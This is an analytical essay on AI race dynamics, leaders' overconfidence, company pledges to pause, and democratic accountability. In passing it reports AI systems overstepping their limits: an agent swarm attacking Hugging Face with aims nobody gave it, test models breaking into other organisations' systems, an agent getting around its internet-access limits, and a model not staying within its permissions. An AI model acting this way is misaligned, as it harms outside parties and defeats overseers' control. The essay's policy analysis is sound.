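The experiment doesn't settle whether overconfidence matters. The researchers did not measure how likely players thought they were to win, as Johnson and his colleagues had in their 2006 wargame. They also had no group playing without a rival, so they can't tell how much of the risk-taking came from competition. And the setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas a loss of control over AI would hurt everyone. The experiment does show that people will often take a known risk when it helps them win.

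### Intelligence Rising

In the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and AI companies over several imagined years of AI development. Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe what facilitators saw in 43 sessions over four years. Races were common and destabilising, and players often reached international agreements that later came under strain.

Katzke and Futerman point out that the games regularly ended with the side that was behind starting a military conflict as its rival neared a decisive breakthrough. The facilitators' explanation was that without an earlier treaty protecting other states' autonomy, those states could see the rival's AI as a threat to their existence. This is the fear of a growing rival that Fearon described, and a state can act on it without expecting an easy victory.

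The game is weak evidence about what governments would do. The people who designed and ran it were already worried about AI races, and they wrote rules under which AI could become powerful enough to threaten every other state. Facilitators also had to decide what happened when players tried something new. The report relies on patterns the organizers noticed. It has no comparison group and doesn't count how often each outcome followed from the same starting point. Players risked nothing by starting a war, and some may have done so to make the game more interesting. The sessions are more useful for finding moves planners have overlooked, such as an attack by the losing side, than for estimating how likely those moves are.

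### What correcting overconfidence would change

Better judgement could prevent some of the races in these models. In the simplified case based on Roussel and colleagues' model, leaders who correct their estimate of the risk from 5 to 15 percent may become willing to pause if they trust the rival to pause too.

If losing control would do only twice as much harm as a safe win would do good, leaders race even when they estimate the risk correctly, as they do in Tan's example. Only a change in the payoffs or in what each side expects of the other would then make a difference. Tan calculates how much of the prize the winner would have to share to make both states wait as long as a planner who counted both sides' losses. In the example where a catastrophe costs each state 300, the loser would need about 46 percent of the prize. Alternatively, the state that deployed first could put up a deposit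 that it would forfeit if it had skipped an independent safety check. The deposit would have to be 600, twice the catastrophe's cost to one state. Tan accepts that nobody could afford this if the catastrophe were global ruin, though he thinks a smaller deposit would still help.

Sharing the prize raises the problem Fearon described, because the stronger side could later break its promise to share. The promise would be easier to believe if that side's advantage were smaller, but then there would also be less reason to race.

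All these models assume a large prize for coming first, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a prize exists. If it does, a government could accept all the evidence from past wars, lower its estimate of its chance of winning safely, and still race because it expects its rival to.

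## What governments and AI firms have claimed, and how the claims have fared

The designer of a model chooses what its players believe, but presidents and company chiefs have made real claims about an AI race, and some of these are now old enough to check.

### What governments have said

Rendall and colleagues report that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence. The Trump administration published its own strategy, *America's AI Action Plan*, in July 2025. It opens with Trump's statement that the United States must "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In the introduction, three White House advisers, including Marco Rubio, called the race "America's to win" and the plan a "roadmap to victory".

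Most of this states a goal, and missing a goal is different from making a bad forecast. Trump's statements of September 2026 are closer to forecasts. RedState's *Trump* (2026), an article on a conservative news site, reports that he told the UN General Assembly the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would keep its lead. He promised that "we will be very careful" and said that the Department of Justice would watch the industry closely. A week earlier, according to RedState, he had written that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. He also compared warnings about AI to predictions of climate catastrophe, which he considers alarmist (NDTV Profit, *More Of A Hoax Than Climate Change*).

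Trump has asserted the first three parts of the safe-win claim, which are that the United States will get there first, that winning settles the matter, and that the lead will last. He proposed keeping AI under control by being careful and enforcing the law. Prosecutors can deter a reckless company, but they usually act after the harm is done, which is too late if people have already lost control of a system. He did not discuss in these remarks whether rivals might use sabotage or war to stop the winner.

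China's best-known official goal for AI is to become a world leader in it by 2030, which its State Council set out in a 2017 plan, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Leading an industry by a certain date is a much smaller ambition than dominating all rivals. When American executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, the state-run Global Times described it as an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony," as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. That month more than 20 governments, mostly European, asked for binding safeguards on the most advanced models, but neither the United States nor China joined them, Khaama Press' *Trump Says US Will Officially Rename AI as 'Super Intelligence'* reports. China's leaders haven't publicly said they want a decisive advantage, but this is weak evidence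 that they don't, because they may privately hope for more than they say.

### What company leaders have said

Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power plants to beat China. In the same year Amodei proposed what he called an entente strategy, in which allied democracies would build powerful AI quickly and restrict their rivals' supply of chips. Authoritarian countries could then become liberal democracies and share the economic benefits, or face a superior military equipped with AI. The strategy assumes that the allies will build powerful AI first, gain a decisive lead, and keep it long enough to bargain with it.

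In January 2026 Amodei gave a reason to expect the lead to last. He wrote that China was "several years behind" in producing advanced chips in quantity and that the critical period for building very powerful AI would probably fall within those years, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that companies had to improve their models more slowly, and he did not claim that victory would be easy. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The other was that, in the attack on Hugging Face, a swarm of agents had pursued aims that nobody had given them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

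In 2023 Amodei thought a pause made little sense because the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. By 2026 he thought researchers could learn a great deal from existing models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Few leaders have published anything like this on the eve of a war. Amodei still wanted the United States to keep its lead.

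Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that AI is a roll of the dice with fixed odds. He wrote that the risks depend on what developers and governments do, and that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". He called a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because, in his view, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

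In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi objected that Amodei asserted all this without arguing for it. Zvi found no explanation of why Anthropic could build AI safely, or how it would notice if it couldn't. Amodei is surely right that careful choices reduce the risk, but that doesn't show they would reduce it enough. Generals' choices also affect how a war goes, but many generals have overestimated that effect.

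Other company leaders have said less about winning. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, named two main dangers: people losing control of AI, and one person or company gaining too much power through it. He agreed with Amodei that "we need to pace the frontier". Mark Zuckerberg, head of Meta, wrote in August 2026 of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". ETV Bharat reported that in September he implied the industry as a whole had no need to slow down, though he pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

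| Speaker | Parts of the safe-win claim | What he said about the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | The United States can get there first, with a decisive lead | Serious; controlling superintelligence is an unsolved problem |
| Trump, September 2026 | The United States is ahead, will stay ahead, and winning settles everything | Others exaggerate it; the government will be careful |
| Zuckerberg, August–September 2026 | None outright | No need for the whole industry to slow down |
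| Altman, September 2026 | None outright | Loss of control and concentrated power |
| Amodei, September–November 2026 | Whoever leads could dominate militarily; control is achievable | Large if companies go too fast, small if they choose well |

Several people in the industry have estimated the risk of catastrophe. In a 2023 interview Amodei put the chance of a catastrophe "on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 percent. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, once put the chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%". In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. He added that the company had no plan yet for keeping superintelligence aligned with human aims. If Amodei's 2023 estimate is right, the chance of a safe win is at most 75 to 90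 percent.

A leader who admits a one-in-four chance of catastrophe may still be too optimistic. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two researchers who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, compares him to a contractor building his first bridge who admits to "maybe a 20 percent chance" of trouble. People who can't deny a risk but don't want to alarm anyone tend to give numbers like that. Bridge engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious failure over fifty years, so Amodei's lower figure of 10 percent is 10,000 times their limit. The comparison shows how much risk the industry tolerates, but not that its estimates are too low, because there are no past superintelligences to check them against.

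In June 2025, Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, gave a different reason for racing. He said he had held back for years, then realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not" and decided he would rather be a participant than a spectator. Tierney describes the same fatalism in leaders who think war is coming anyway. Correcting for overconfidence would not change Musk's decision, since it didn't depend on expecting a good outcome.

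### How far ahead the United States is

The size of the American lead is the claim that outsiders can check most easily, though the answer depends on what they measure.

| Measure | Estimate | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of data centres | The United States has more than ten times as many | RedState, from published counts |
| Making advanced chips in quantity | China is several years behind | Amodei, January 2026 |
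| Best AI models | China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind | Amodei, November 2026 |
| Best AI models | China was 7 months behind on average from 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Best AI models | China is 2 to 3 months behind | An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, 2026 |
| Use of AI across the economy | China is probably ahead | The same opinion piece |

Trump's claim that the US is ahead "by a lot" is fair for data centres and chips but hard to defend for models. He was right about who was ahead, since Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American. The Cipher Brief's piece gives no method for its figure of 2 to 3 months. Amodei's figure comes from Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which summarises his November essay. He has reasons to overstate or understate it, because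 a longer lead makes a slowdown look more feasible and a shorter one strengthens his case for export controls.

*Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems. Anyone can download many of these systems. A lead over one laboratory could last if that laboratory had setbacks, but all seven are unlikely to have setbacks at the same time.

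How much a lead measured in months matters also depends on how fast AI is improving. A seven-month gap means that China's best model today matches the best American model of seven months ago. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every seven months, the leader's systems can handle tasks twice as long as the follower's. If it doubles every four months, the same gap means tasks about 3.4 times as long. A lead that stays the same in months could therefore become more useful as progress speeds up, which supports Aschenbrenner's view that a small lead might grow.

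The same figures are a problem for Amodei's plan. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei argued in his September essay that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because any more would let Chinese projects pull ahead. But he also hoped to gain an extra year or two for safety research. If the lead is seven months, American companies can provide at most seven of those 12 to 24 months by themselves. The rest would have to come from China slowing down too, or from tighter chip controls lengthening the lead.

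### Promises to stop

A leader who promises a limited war is also promising that he can stop when he chooses. The nearest equivalent in AI is a company's promise to pause if its safety work falls behind.

Anthropic made such a promise in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy. It revised the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Models of AI races predict this behaviour, since stopping alone achieves little if rivals continue. But Anthropic weakened the promise under competition before it had to stop training to keep it. An outsider who relied on the 2023 policy to predict what Anthropic would do under pressure would have been too optimistic.

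Companies' assurances that they could test dangerous abilities safely also fared badly in 2026, when both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' systems.

Yet the companies did slow down that year, which many people had thought competition would never allow. In August OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until the 28th, as it described in *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it paused more work on its most capable models after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions.

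Anthropic moved the first main stage of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. Anthropic intends to wait longer if the improvements are not good enough by January. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic has stopped releasing new frontier models to the public until it gets better at detecting misuse.

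These pauses count against a simple comparison with 1914, when the German army's timetable left little room to stop. But they lasted only weeks, and OpenAI's followed trouble that had already happened. Anthropic's delay is better evidence of caution because it came before any such trouble. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google did not join in and released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

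Anthropic is also testing a rule that it will wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it for research on more capable successors. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long. He may be right that a company that waited much longer on its own would fall behind its competitors. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wants to ban superintelligence, thinks slowing down is not enough, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

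### Forecasts that were too low

People who doubt the companies' claims also have a poor record. In 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do by mid-2022 on a set of competition maths problems. The forecasters expected the best system to solve about 13 percent, and it solved 50 percent. The combined estimate of AI experts surveyed in 2022 gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at all tasks by 2060. In a survey a year later, the date was 2047. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys experts and successful forecasters, said that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

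Company leaders have sometimes predicted faster progress than occurred. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. More than a year later, Anthropic put the figure at over 80 percent for its own systems, and its staff use AI far more than most programmers do. He was right that the share would rise, but he expected it to happen too soon. Most outside forecasters would have predicted a much lower figure, so he may still have been closer than they were.

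Leaders' overconfidence before wars should not count equally against every part of the claim that an AI race can be won safely. Claims about how soon AI will be able to do something have often done better than sceptics expected. That record supports the view that somebody will build much more capable AI, and perhaps that today's leaders know roughly when, but it is not evidence that they will control it. If progress is faster than expected, companies have less time to make the systems safe, and a leader who had planned safety work around the slower forecast would be unprepared.

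### From a lead to a victory

Andrew Lohn argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* that winning an AI race guarantees no economic, social or military benefit. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, published the paper in September 2026. Lohn describes three steps a country must complete to benefit, and it can fail at any of them. First, it must build and deploy better AI. Second, the AI must give it an advantage at something specific, such as finding weaknesses in an enemy's computers. Third, the country needs a theory of victory, an account of how that advantage leads to the result it wants despite the adversary's efforts to prevent it.

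Lohn sorts competitive advantages into eight types and finds that AI could be decisive, substantial, negligible or even counterproductive, depending on the task. Its advantage would be negligible in noughts and crosses, for example, because a supercomputer cannot beat a child who knows how to force a draw. He expects AI to give some decisive advantages, but thinks bottlenecks and enemy countermeasures will limit their number. A lead in AI may also be "too small and fleeting" to provide many.

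CSET's report describes six theories of victory, including cooperation, dominance and denial. In cooperation, countries seek arrangements that benefit everyone, for example by spreading the supply chain and the rewards among partners. In dominance, the stronger side enforces its will on a weaker one that can do little about it. Lohn writes that dominance has been the main American approach to AI. In denial, a country stops its adversaries from achieving their goals, as the United States tries to do with export controls.

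The claim that an AI race can be won safely is a theory of dominance, and dominance needs all five parts to go right. Denial requires much less, and a country in second place could practise it, just as Ukraine kept Russia out of Kyiv although it was the weaker power. Cooperation needs no lead at all. Overconfidence about its lead would therefore hurt a government most under dominance and least under cooperation. A government that doubted its own forecasts would have a reason to prefer a plan that still worked if they were wrong.

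CNAS (2026) reached a similar conclusion in August. A state that built artificial general intelligence first would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, which would be impractical where the AI cost more than other ways of doing the job. Bauschard asks what a country would lead in, by how much and for how long. A country with higher benchmark scores would still need minerals, factories and trained engineers for AI-driven drones. The United States might have better models while China used its own in more factories and vehicles.

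Bauschard also thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI could escape human control but assuming, when he discusses China, that the same systems will obey whichever government built them. This is not quite fair, because Amodei treats loss of control and domination as alternatives. In the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei writes that Chinese projects might lose control of their AI, and that "even if they avoid those risks" they could dominate democracies. But if a lead would let China dominate others, an American lead would let the United States do the same, so Chinese leaders have reason to fear it. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning that they might move against Taiwan before an American lead became permanent.

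### Who gains from the race story

The idea that the United States must beat China has been useful to the companies that promote it. Transformer's article, whose author also co-wrote a research paper on the subject, traces the idea to 2017, when American companies and defence circles reacted to China's AI plan. In 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting American innovation would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War".

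Scale AI and Palantir, a software company that works for the military, both pressed the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. The Pentagon's annual request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won one worth $249 million. Lobbying may have caused the increase, but ChatGPT also came out in those years and would have drawn military interest anyway. When the White House published its Action Plan, it collected endorsements from companies. According to the American Presidency Project, the chief executive of the software firm Box praised its mission "to win the AI race".

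The story of an AI race has been used to support opposite policies, so it tells us little about why people favor the policies they do. Under President Biden, officials used it to justify strict controls on chip exports, partly because some believed that whoever reached artificial general intelligence first would gain lasting dominance. Under Trump, it became an argument for removing regulations. The Transformer article accepts that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns". Transformer's main funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), also funded CSET and the research group RAND, both of which shaped the Biden administration's thinking, so critics and some promoters of the story have had the same backer.

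A commercial motive makes a claim weaker evidence, though the claim may still be true. A defence contractor would probably warn that China was racing whether or not it was. The same warning deserves much more weight from someone who loses money by giving it.

### Belief and salesmanship

Amodei's call for a slowdown shows how hard it is to separate concern about safety from commercial interest. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Amodei made the call, Anthropic was leading its American competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. The company was telling investors that its possible market was worth $30 trillion. A rule that slowed everyone would have protected its position, and a warning that its product is dangerously powerful also advertises the product. Amodei's second essay appeared less than two weeks after the shares began trading.

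Sincere fear would also produce both essays, so the words alone can't show whether they are salesmanship. Actions that put a company at a disadvantage are better evidence. Anthropic delayed a training run, though its rivals had not delayed theirs, and moved technical staff away from building models. It would have had little reason to do either if the essays were pure salesmanship. A sceptic can reply that the new shareholders may value a reputation for caution, and that a company already in the lead can spare six weeks.

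Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after publishing his 2024 essay. Transformer reports that it manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres, which would all profit from a race. Critics see a conflict of interest, and he does profit if governments accept his argument. But someone who believed the prediction would also invest in it. Hitler's cuts to arms production showed that he was sincerely confident in 1941, but he was still wrong.

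Some executives may not know how strongly they believe their own estimates of AI risk. *Making Sense of the Death Race* suggests that people who talk calmly about a 10 or 20 percent chance of human extinction have accepted the argument without imagining the event. It attributes this to a culture that has grown used to extreme risk and to the ordinary optimism of founders. This is a guess about other people's states of mind, and people can talk calmly about odds they believe, as surgeons do.

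The clearest evidence that fear of losing control is sincere comes from employees who gave something up to voice it. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and, according to RedState, warned that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before 2030. NDTV reported that he left before his shares in the company had vested. Hubinger, who publicly agreed with him, kept his job and said that Anthropic was trying its best. Their statements show that some of the people closest to the work don't share the confidence of those who promise a safe win, though they too could be wrong about the danger.

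## Whether democratic accountability restrains overconfident leaders

Voters can remove a leader from office, and some political scientists think the fear of removal makes elected leaders choose their wars more carefully than dictators do. If they are right, and if the same fear makes leaders careful in a technology race, an elected government's claim that it can win an AI race safely deserves less doubt than the general record of wars suggests.

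### Why elected leaders might choose better

In *Democracies at War* (2002), the political scientists Dan Reiter and Allan Stam argue that elected leaders start wars only when they are very confident of winning, because they would probably lose office if defeated. A dictator can use repression to stay in power after a defeat, so he risks less by starting a war he is unlikely to win. They also argue that elected leaders should judge their chances better, because the press and the opposition can criticise their plans and officers promoted on merit can give them bad news without fear.

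Fear of losing office makes a leader demand better odds before going to war, while open debate helps him estimate those odds more accurately. Only the debate reduces overconfidence. Suppose every leader overrates his chances by 20 percentage points. An elected leader attacks only if he thinks he has at least an 80 percent chance of winning, while a dictator needs only 50 percent. The elected leader's true chance is then at least 60 percent, and the dictator's may be as low as 30. The democracy will win more of its wars even though its leader is just as overconfident as the dictator.

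Reiter and Stam tested their theory on 197 cases of a country winning or losing a war since 1815.

| Type of government | Won wars it started | Won its other wars |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 14 of 15 (93 percent) | 12 of 19 (63 percent) |
| Mixed | 21 of 36 (58 percent) | 18 of 45 (40 percent) |
| Dictatorship | 21 of 35 (60 percent) | 16 of 47 (34 percent) |

Democracies did best in the wars they started, as expected if their leaders choose wars carefully. They also did better than other governments in wars they hadn't started, so careful choice can't be the whole explanation. Reiter and Stam think part of the difference is that democratic soldiers show more initiative in battle.

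### Unfair fights and missing draws

Fifteen cases are few, and critics have objected to how scholars chose and counted them. Michael Desch, another political scientist, argued in *Democracy and Victory* (2002) that most of the wars are unfair tests. For example, the data count the defeat of Nazi Germany as a victory for Britain and the United States, although Germany suffered about three quarters of its casualties on the Soviet front. The Allies also made 3.8 times as much iron and steel as the European Axis powers.

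Desch started with 75 wars and excluded 54 as unfair tests. He dropped wars in which a dictatorship supplied most of the winning alliance's strength, wars in which one side was far more powerful, and wars that mattered much more to one side than to the other. The more democratic side won 12 of the remaining 21, or 57 percent. Before these exclusions, it had won 71 percent of the wars with a clear result.

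Desch's method excludes lopsided wars, which removes some of the evidence for the theory he is testing. If democracies win because they pick weak opponents, the effect should appear in those wars. In his statistical test, the estimated effect of democracy was almost the same with the 34 fair cases as with all 197. It lost statistical significance because the smaller sample made the estimate more than twice as uncertain. So the test leaves the theory unproven but doesn't refute it.

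Desch argues more convincingly that wealth, secure borders and strong allies help countries both to become democratic and to win wars. Britain has won 35 of the 43 wars it has fought since 1648, and for much of that time it was not a democracy. France, with more exposed borders, won 18 of 31. Britain, Israel and the United States account for more than half of the cases involving the most democratic states, so the high win rate may reflect the circumstances of those three countries.

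Alexander Downes (2009) argues in *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?* that democracies' advantage in war is no longer statistically significant once the count includes draws. Because there are so few cases, adding three draws to the 15 wars that democracies started would lower their win rate from 93 percent to 78.

Scholars also disagree about what counts as a draw. Israel invaded Lebanon in 1982 and drove the Palestine Liberation Organization out of Beirut, then got stuck in a long occupation. Reiter and Stam code the war as a victory because Israel achieved its military aims, while Desch codes it as a draw. Reiter replies in *A Closer Look at Case Studies on Democracy, Selection Effects, and Victory* (2010) that a stricter standard would also turn many dictators' victories into defeats, such as Germany's conquests of 1940. This is a fair defence of the comparison between democracies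 and dictatorships, but a count of military victories still doesn't capture bad forecasts like the American one for Iraq.

### Vietnam

Downes also examined President Lyndon Johnson's decision to escalate the Vietnam War in 1965. Johnson's senior officials knew that escalation was likely to lead to a long and costly stalemate. He chose it anyway, partly because he expected withdrawal to cause a backlash that would destroy his social reforms. Fear of the voters therefore helped push him into a war with poor odds, which democratic accountability is supposed to prevent.

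Reiter accepts much of this but thinks it fits his theory. The public's expectations were as sober as the president's. In December 1965 only 7 percent of Americans expected a clear-cut victory in Vietnam, and 69 percent expected a compromise. Yet most supported the war, because they thought losing South Vietnam would be very damaging. Reiter and Stam had already argued that people accept worse odds when more is at stake. Voters did eventually punish Johnson, who gave up running for re-election in 1968.

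If Reiter is right, Vietnam is weak evidence that leaders are overconfident about winning. It is better evidence that leaders and the public can overestimate the harm of holding back, since the chain of Communist gains that Americans feared did not happen. People who think that China will dominate the world if it builds powerful AI first may be making the same mistake, and so may accept poor odds of a safe win.

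### When open debate fails

Public debate is supposed to expose bad plans, and before the 2003 invasion of Iraq it did not. The Bush administration exaggerated the threat from Saddam Hussein, and most of the information needed to show this was available before the war, according to Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*. He gives five reasons why the exaggeration succeeded:

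- Officials changed the question from how to contain a regional aggressor to how to prevent a terrorist attack on the United States.
- They controlled the intelligence agencies, publicised the reports that helped their case and suppressed others.
- The public trusts a president on foreign policy more than it trusts his critics.
- The press, independent experts and the opposition party failed to check the claims, and may be too weak to do so in general.
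- The attacks of 11 September 2001 had created a sense of crisis.

Only the fifth factor was specific to that moment. Kaufmann concludes that similar failures could recur, though he grants that one case can't predict the future. *Militarized Patriotism* (2007) disputes his diagnosis. It attributes the failure to the opposition's silence in early 2002 and its later defeat in the political struggle, rather than to presidential power or public fear.

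The claims about the threat met some opposition, but the administration's forecast of a short and cheap occupation, which needed checking most, got less debate. Kaufmann notes that it went almost unchallenged. General Shinseki's warning about troop numbers was an exception, but he gave it four months after Congress had authorised the war.

Israel's 1982 invasion of Lebanon shows another weakness. Prime Minister Menachem Begin refused to invade after his cabinet approved a plan by only 11 votes to 7, and went ahead a few weeks later when the vote was 14 to 2. Reiter sees this as the democratic process at work, since Begin wanted broad support before he acted. But Reiter also thinks Ariel Sharon, the defence minister, could steer the cabinet towards a larger war because most of its members knew little about military affairs. Sharon's deputy warned that the plan would lead to fighting with Syria,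 and the cabinet ignored him. Ministers who must judge an AI company's assurances about its models are in much the same position, and they usually have no insider to contradict the company.

### Dictators who answer to someone

Comparing democracies with dictatorships hides large differences among dictatorships. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), the political scientist Jessica Weeks asks whether regime insiders can remove the leader and whether they are inclined to use force. She finds that regimes whose civilian party officials can remove the leader are no more warlike than democracies. Officers in a military junta can also remove the leader, but they are more likely than civilians to favor force. A personalist ruler, such as Saddam Hussein, has no colleagues strong enough to stop him.

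Weeks argues in *Dictators at War and Peace* that juntas and personalist rulers start more conflicts than other regimes, and that personalist rulers are less likely than some others to win the wars they start. She thinks this is partly because men who have taken power by violence tend to expect violence to work, and their aides have good reason not to contradict them. Like Reiter and Stam, she argues that accountability restrains leaders, but she thinks leaders can be accountable without elections.

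China is hard to place in this scheme. *Checks and Balances*, an online course text, describes it as a non-democracy with several centres of power. But Xi Jinping ended the limit on presidential terms in 2018 and has filled the top posts with his allies, so he may now have few colleagues who could stop him. The party can stop companies. In November 2020 regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, a huge payments firm, two days before trading was due to begin. Since 2023 companies have also had to submit many public chatbots to a security review, which is largely about political content. The Chinese government can therefore restrain a reckless company faster than the US government can, but outsiders can't tell who would restrain China's own leaders.

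### What voters can see

Voters can see from casualties during a war that something is going wrong, but they can't see a small added chance of losing control of AI. Suppose a careful government accepts a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year and a reckless one accepts 3 percent. Over a four-year term, the careful government has a 96 percent chance of avoiding a catastrophe and the reckless one 89 percent. Four years without a catastrophe should therefore raise a voter's odds that the government was careful by a factor of only about 1.09. If a catastrophe does happen, it may be too late for an election to matter.

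Reiter and Stam distinguish three ways voters can hold a leader to account. They can punish him for past failures, choose the candidate who seems best able to handle the future, or withhold consent when he makes a decision. Punishment works poorly against a rare disaster. Choosing a leader for the future works only if voters know enough to compare the candidates' policies on AI.

In Reiter and Stam's account of war, consent at the time of the decision matters most, and it is the hardest restraint to reproduce in an AI race. Begin needed a cabinet vote before he could invade Lebanon, but a government that drifts into an AI race never has to ask whether it should race. The threat of punishment by voters is also weaker because American law bars Trump from a third term, though his party will still face the voters.

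Accountability should work better for smaller accidents that people can see. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents harmed a known victim and gave journalists and politicians something definite to ask about. Such accidents might prompt public scrutiny of AI, as early casualties do of a war, as long as smaller accidents precede the serious danger. A system that behaves well until it is too powerful to stop would give no such warning.

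### Secret programmes

Reiter concedes that secrecy is a problem for his theory. Planning in private can help a country surprise its enemy, but it also shuts out critics who might find flaws in the plan. For example, there was no public debate before the Bay of Pigs invasion. He replies that such cases are not the norm, since the United States openly debated most of its major wars. In their book, he and Stam argue that democracies acting covertly behave more like other states and get into doomed ventures.

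Governments have stronger reasons to hide a technology race than a war, because a rival who learns the method can copy it. In the Manhattan Project, a democracy raced to build a decisive weapon, and hardly anyone outside the project knew enough to object. Harry Truman did not learn its details until after he became president in April 1945. A government project to build superintelligence would probably be just as secret.

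The present AI race is more open than that. Companies sell many of their models, researchers test them, and executives argue in public about how fast to go, so this part of the democratic argument still holds to some extent. But companies know far more than anyone else about their unreleased models, an advantage like the one the Bush administration had in controlling intelligence. Unlike that intelligence, this information is held by several competing companies, and one of them may gain by revealing what another would prefer to hide.

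### Elections that reward racing

Even well-informed voters can push a leader towards a race. John Kennedy gained from campaigning on the missile gap in 1960, but no candidate could have gained much from saying that the United States was building too many missiles.

A leader who cares only about keeping office compares the risks of failures that voters would notice. Suppose racing adds 3 percentage points to the chance of a disaster before the next election, while holding back adds 30 points to the chance that a rival visibly takes the lead. If either would lose him the election, holding back is ten times as risky for him. Racing is then in his interest even if the disaster would be a thousand times worse for the country than falling behind. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning resembles Johnson's in 1965.

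Gallup found in 2025 that 80 percent of American adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if these slowed development. Most also thought it important that the United States have more advanced AI than other countries. People can consistently want both, and politicians can appeal to whichever majority suits them. Kaufmann's account of Iraq suggests that the side that chooses which question the public debates has a large advantage. Polls are also weak evidence of how many people would change their vote over AI.

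Lobbying skews the debate further. According to a chapter published by the Cato Institute, interest groups dominate public debates about risk because a few people gain a lot from an expensive policy while everyone else pays a little. That fits AI fairly well. In 2025, backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman pledged more than $100 million to a political group that opposes strict state regulation. Supporters of safety rules have set up their own groups, so politicians hear from both sides.

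### What the laws do

Voters have had some effect through state governments. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. The law defines these as events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state and may not punish employees who warn of such dangers. New York adopted a similar law three months later. The largest fines in both states are small for companies that spend billions on data centres, and neither state requires a licence to build a powerful model.

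These laws mainly strengthen the open-debate part of the democratic argument. Outsiders who can read a company's safety plan and learn of its accidents are better able to challenge its claim to have everything under control. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed a stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. Illinois addressed a more familiar danger in 2025 when it banned AI systems from providing therapy. Legislators seem more willing to ban a harm that voters already recognise than to limit one that may never happen.

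The federal government has moved in the opposite direction. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision meant to discourage states from regulating AI for ten years. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that he considered too burdensome. Elected politicians can refuse the industry something it wants, but much of that restraint depends on who holds office.

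### Boards and investors

Chief executives make many of the decisions in an AI race, and voters can't remove them. They answer to boards and investors, who resemble the regime insiders in Weeks's work. Her juntas are the closest match, because their officers could hold a leader to account but were inclined to use force. Investors can similarly dismiss a chief executive, but they usually want the company to grow faster.

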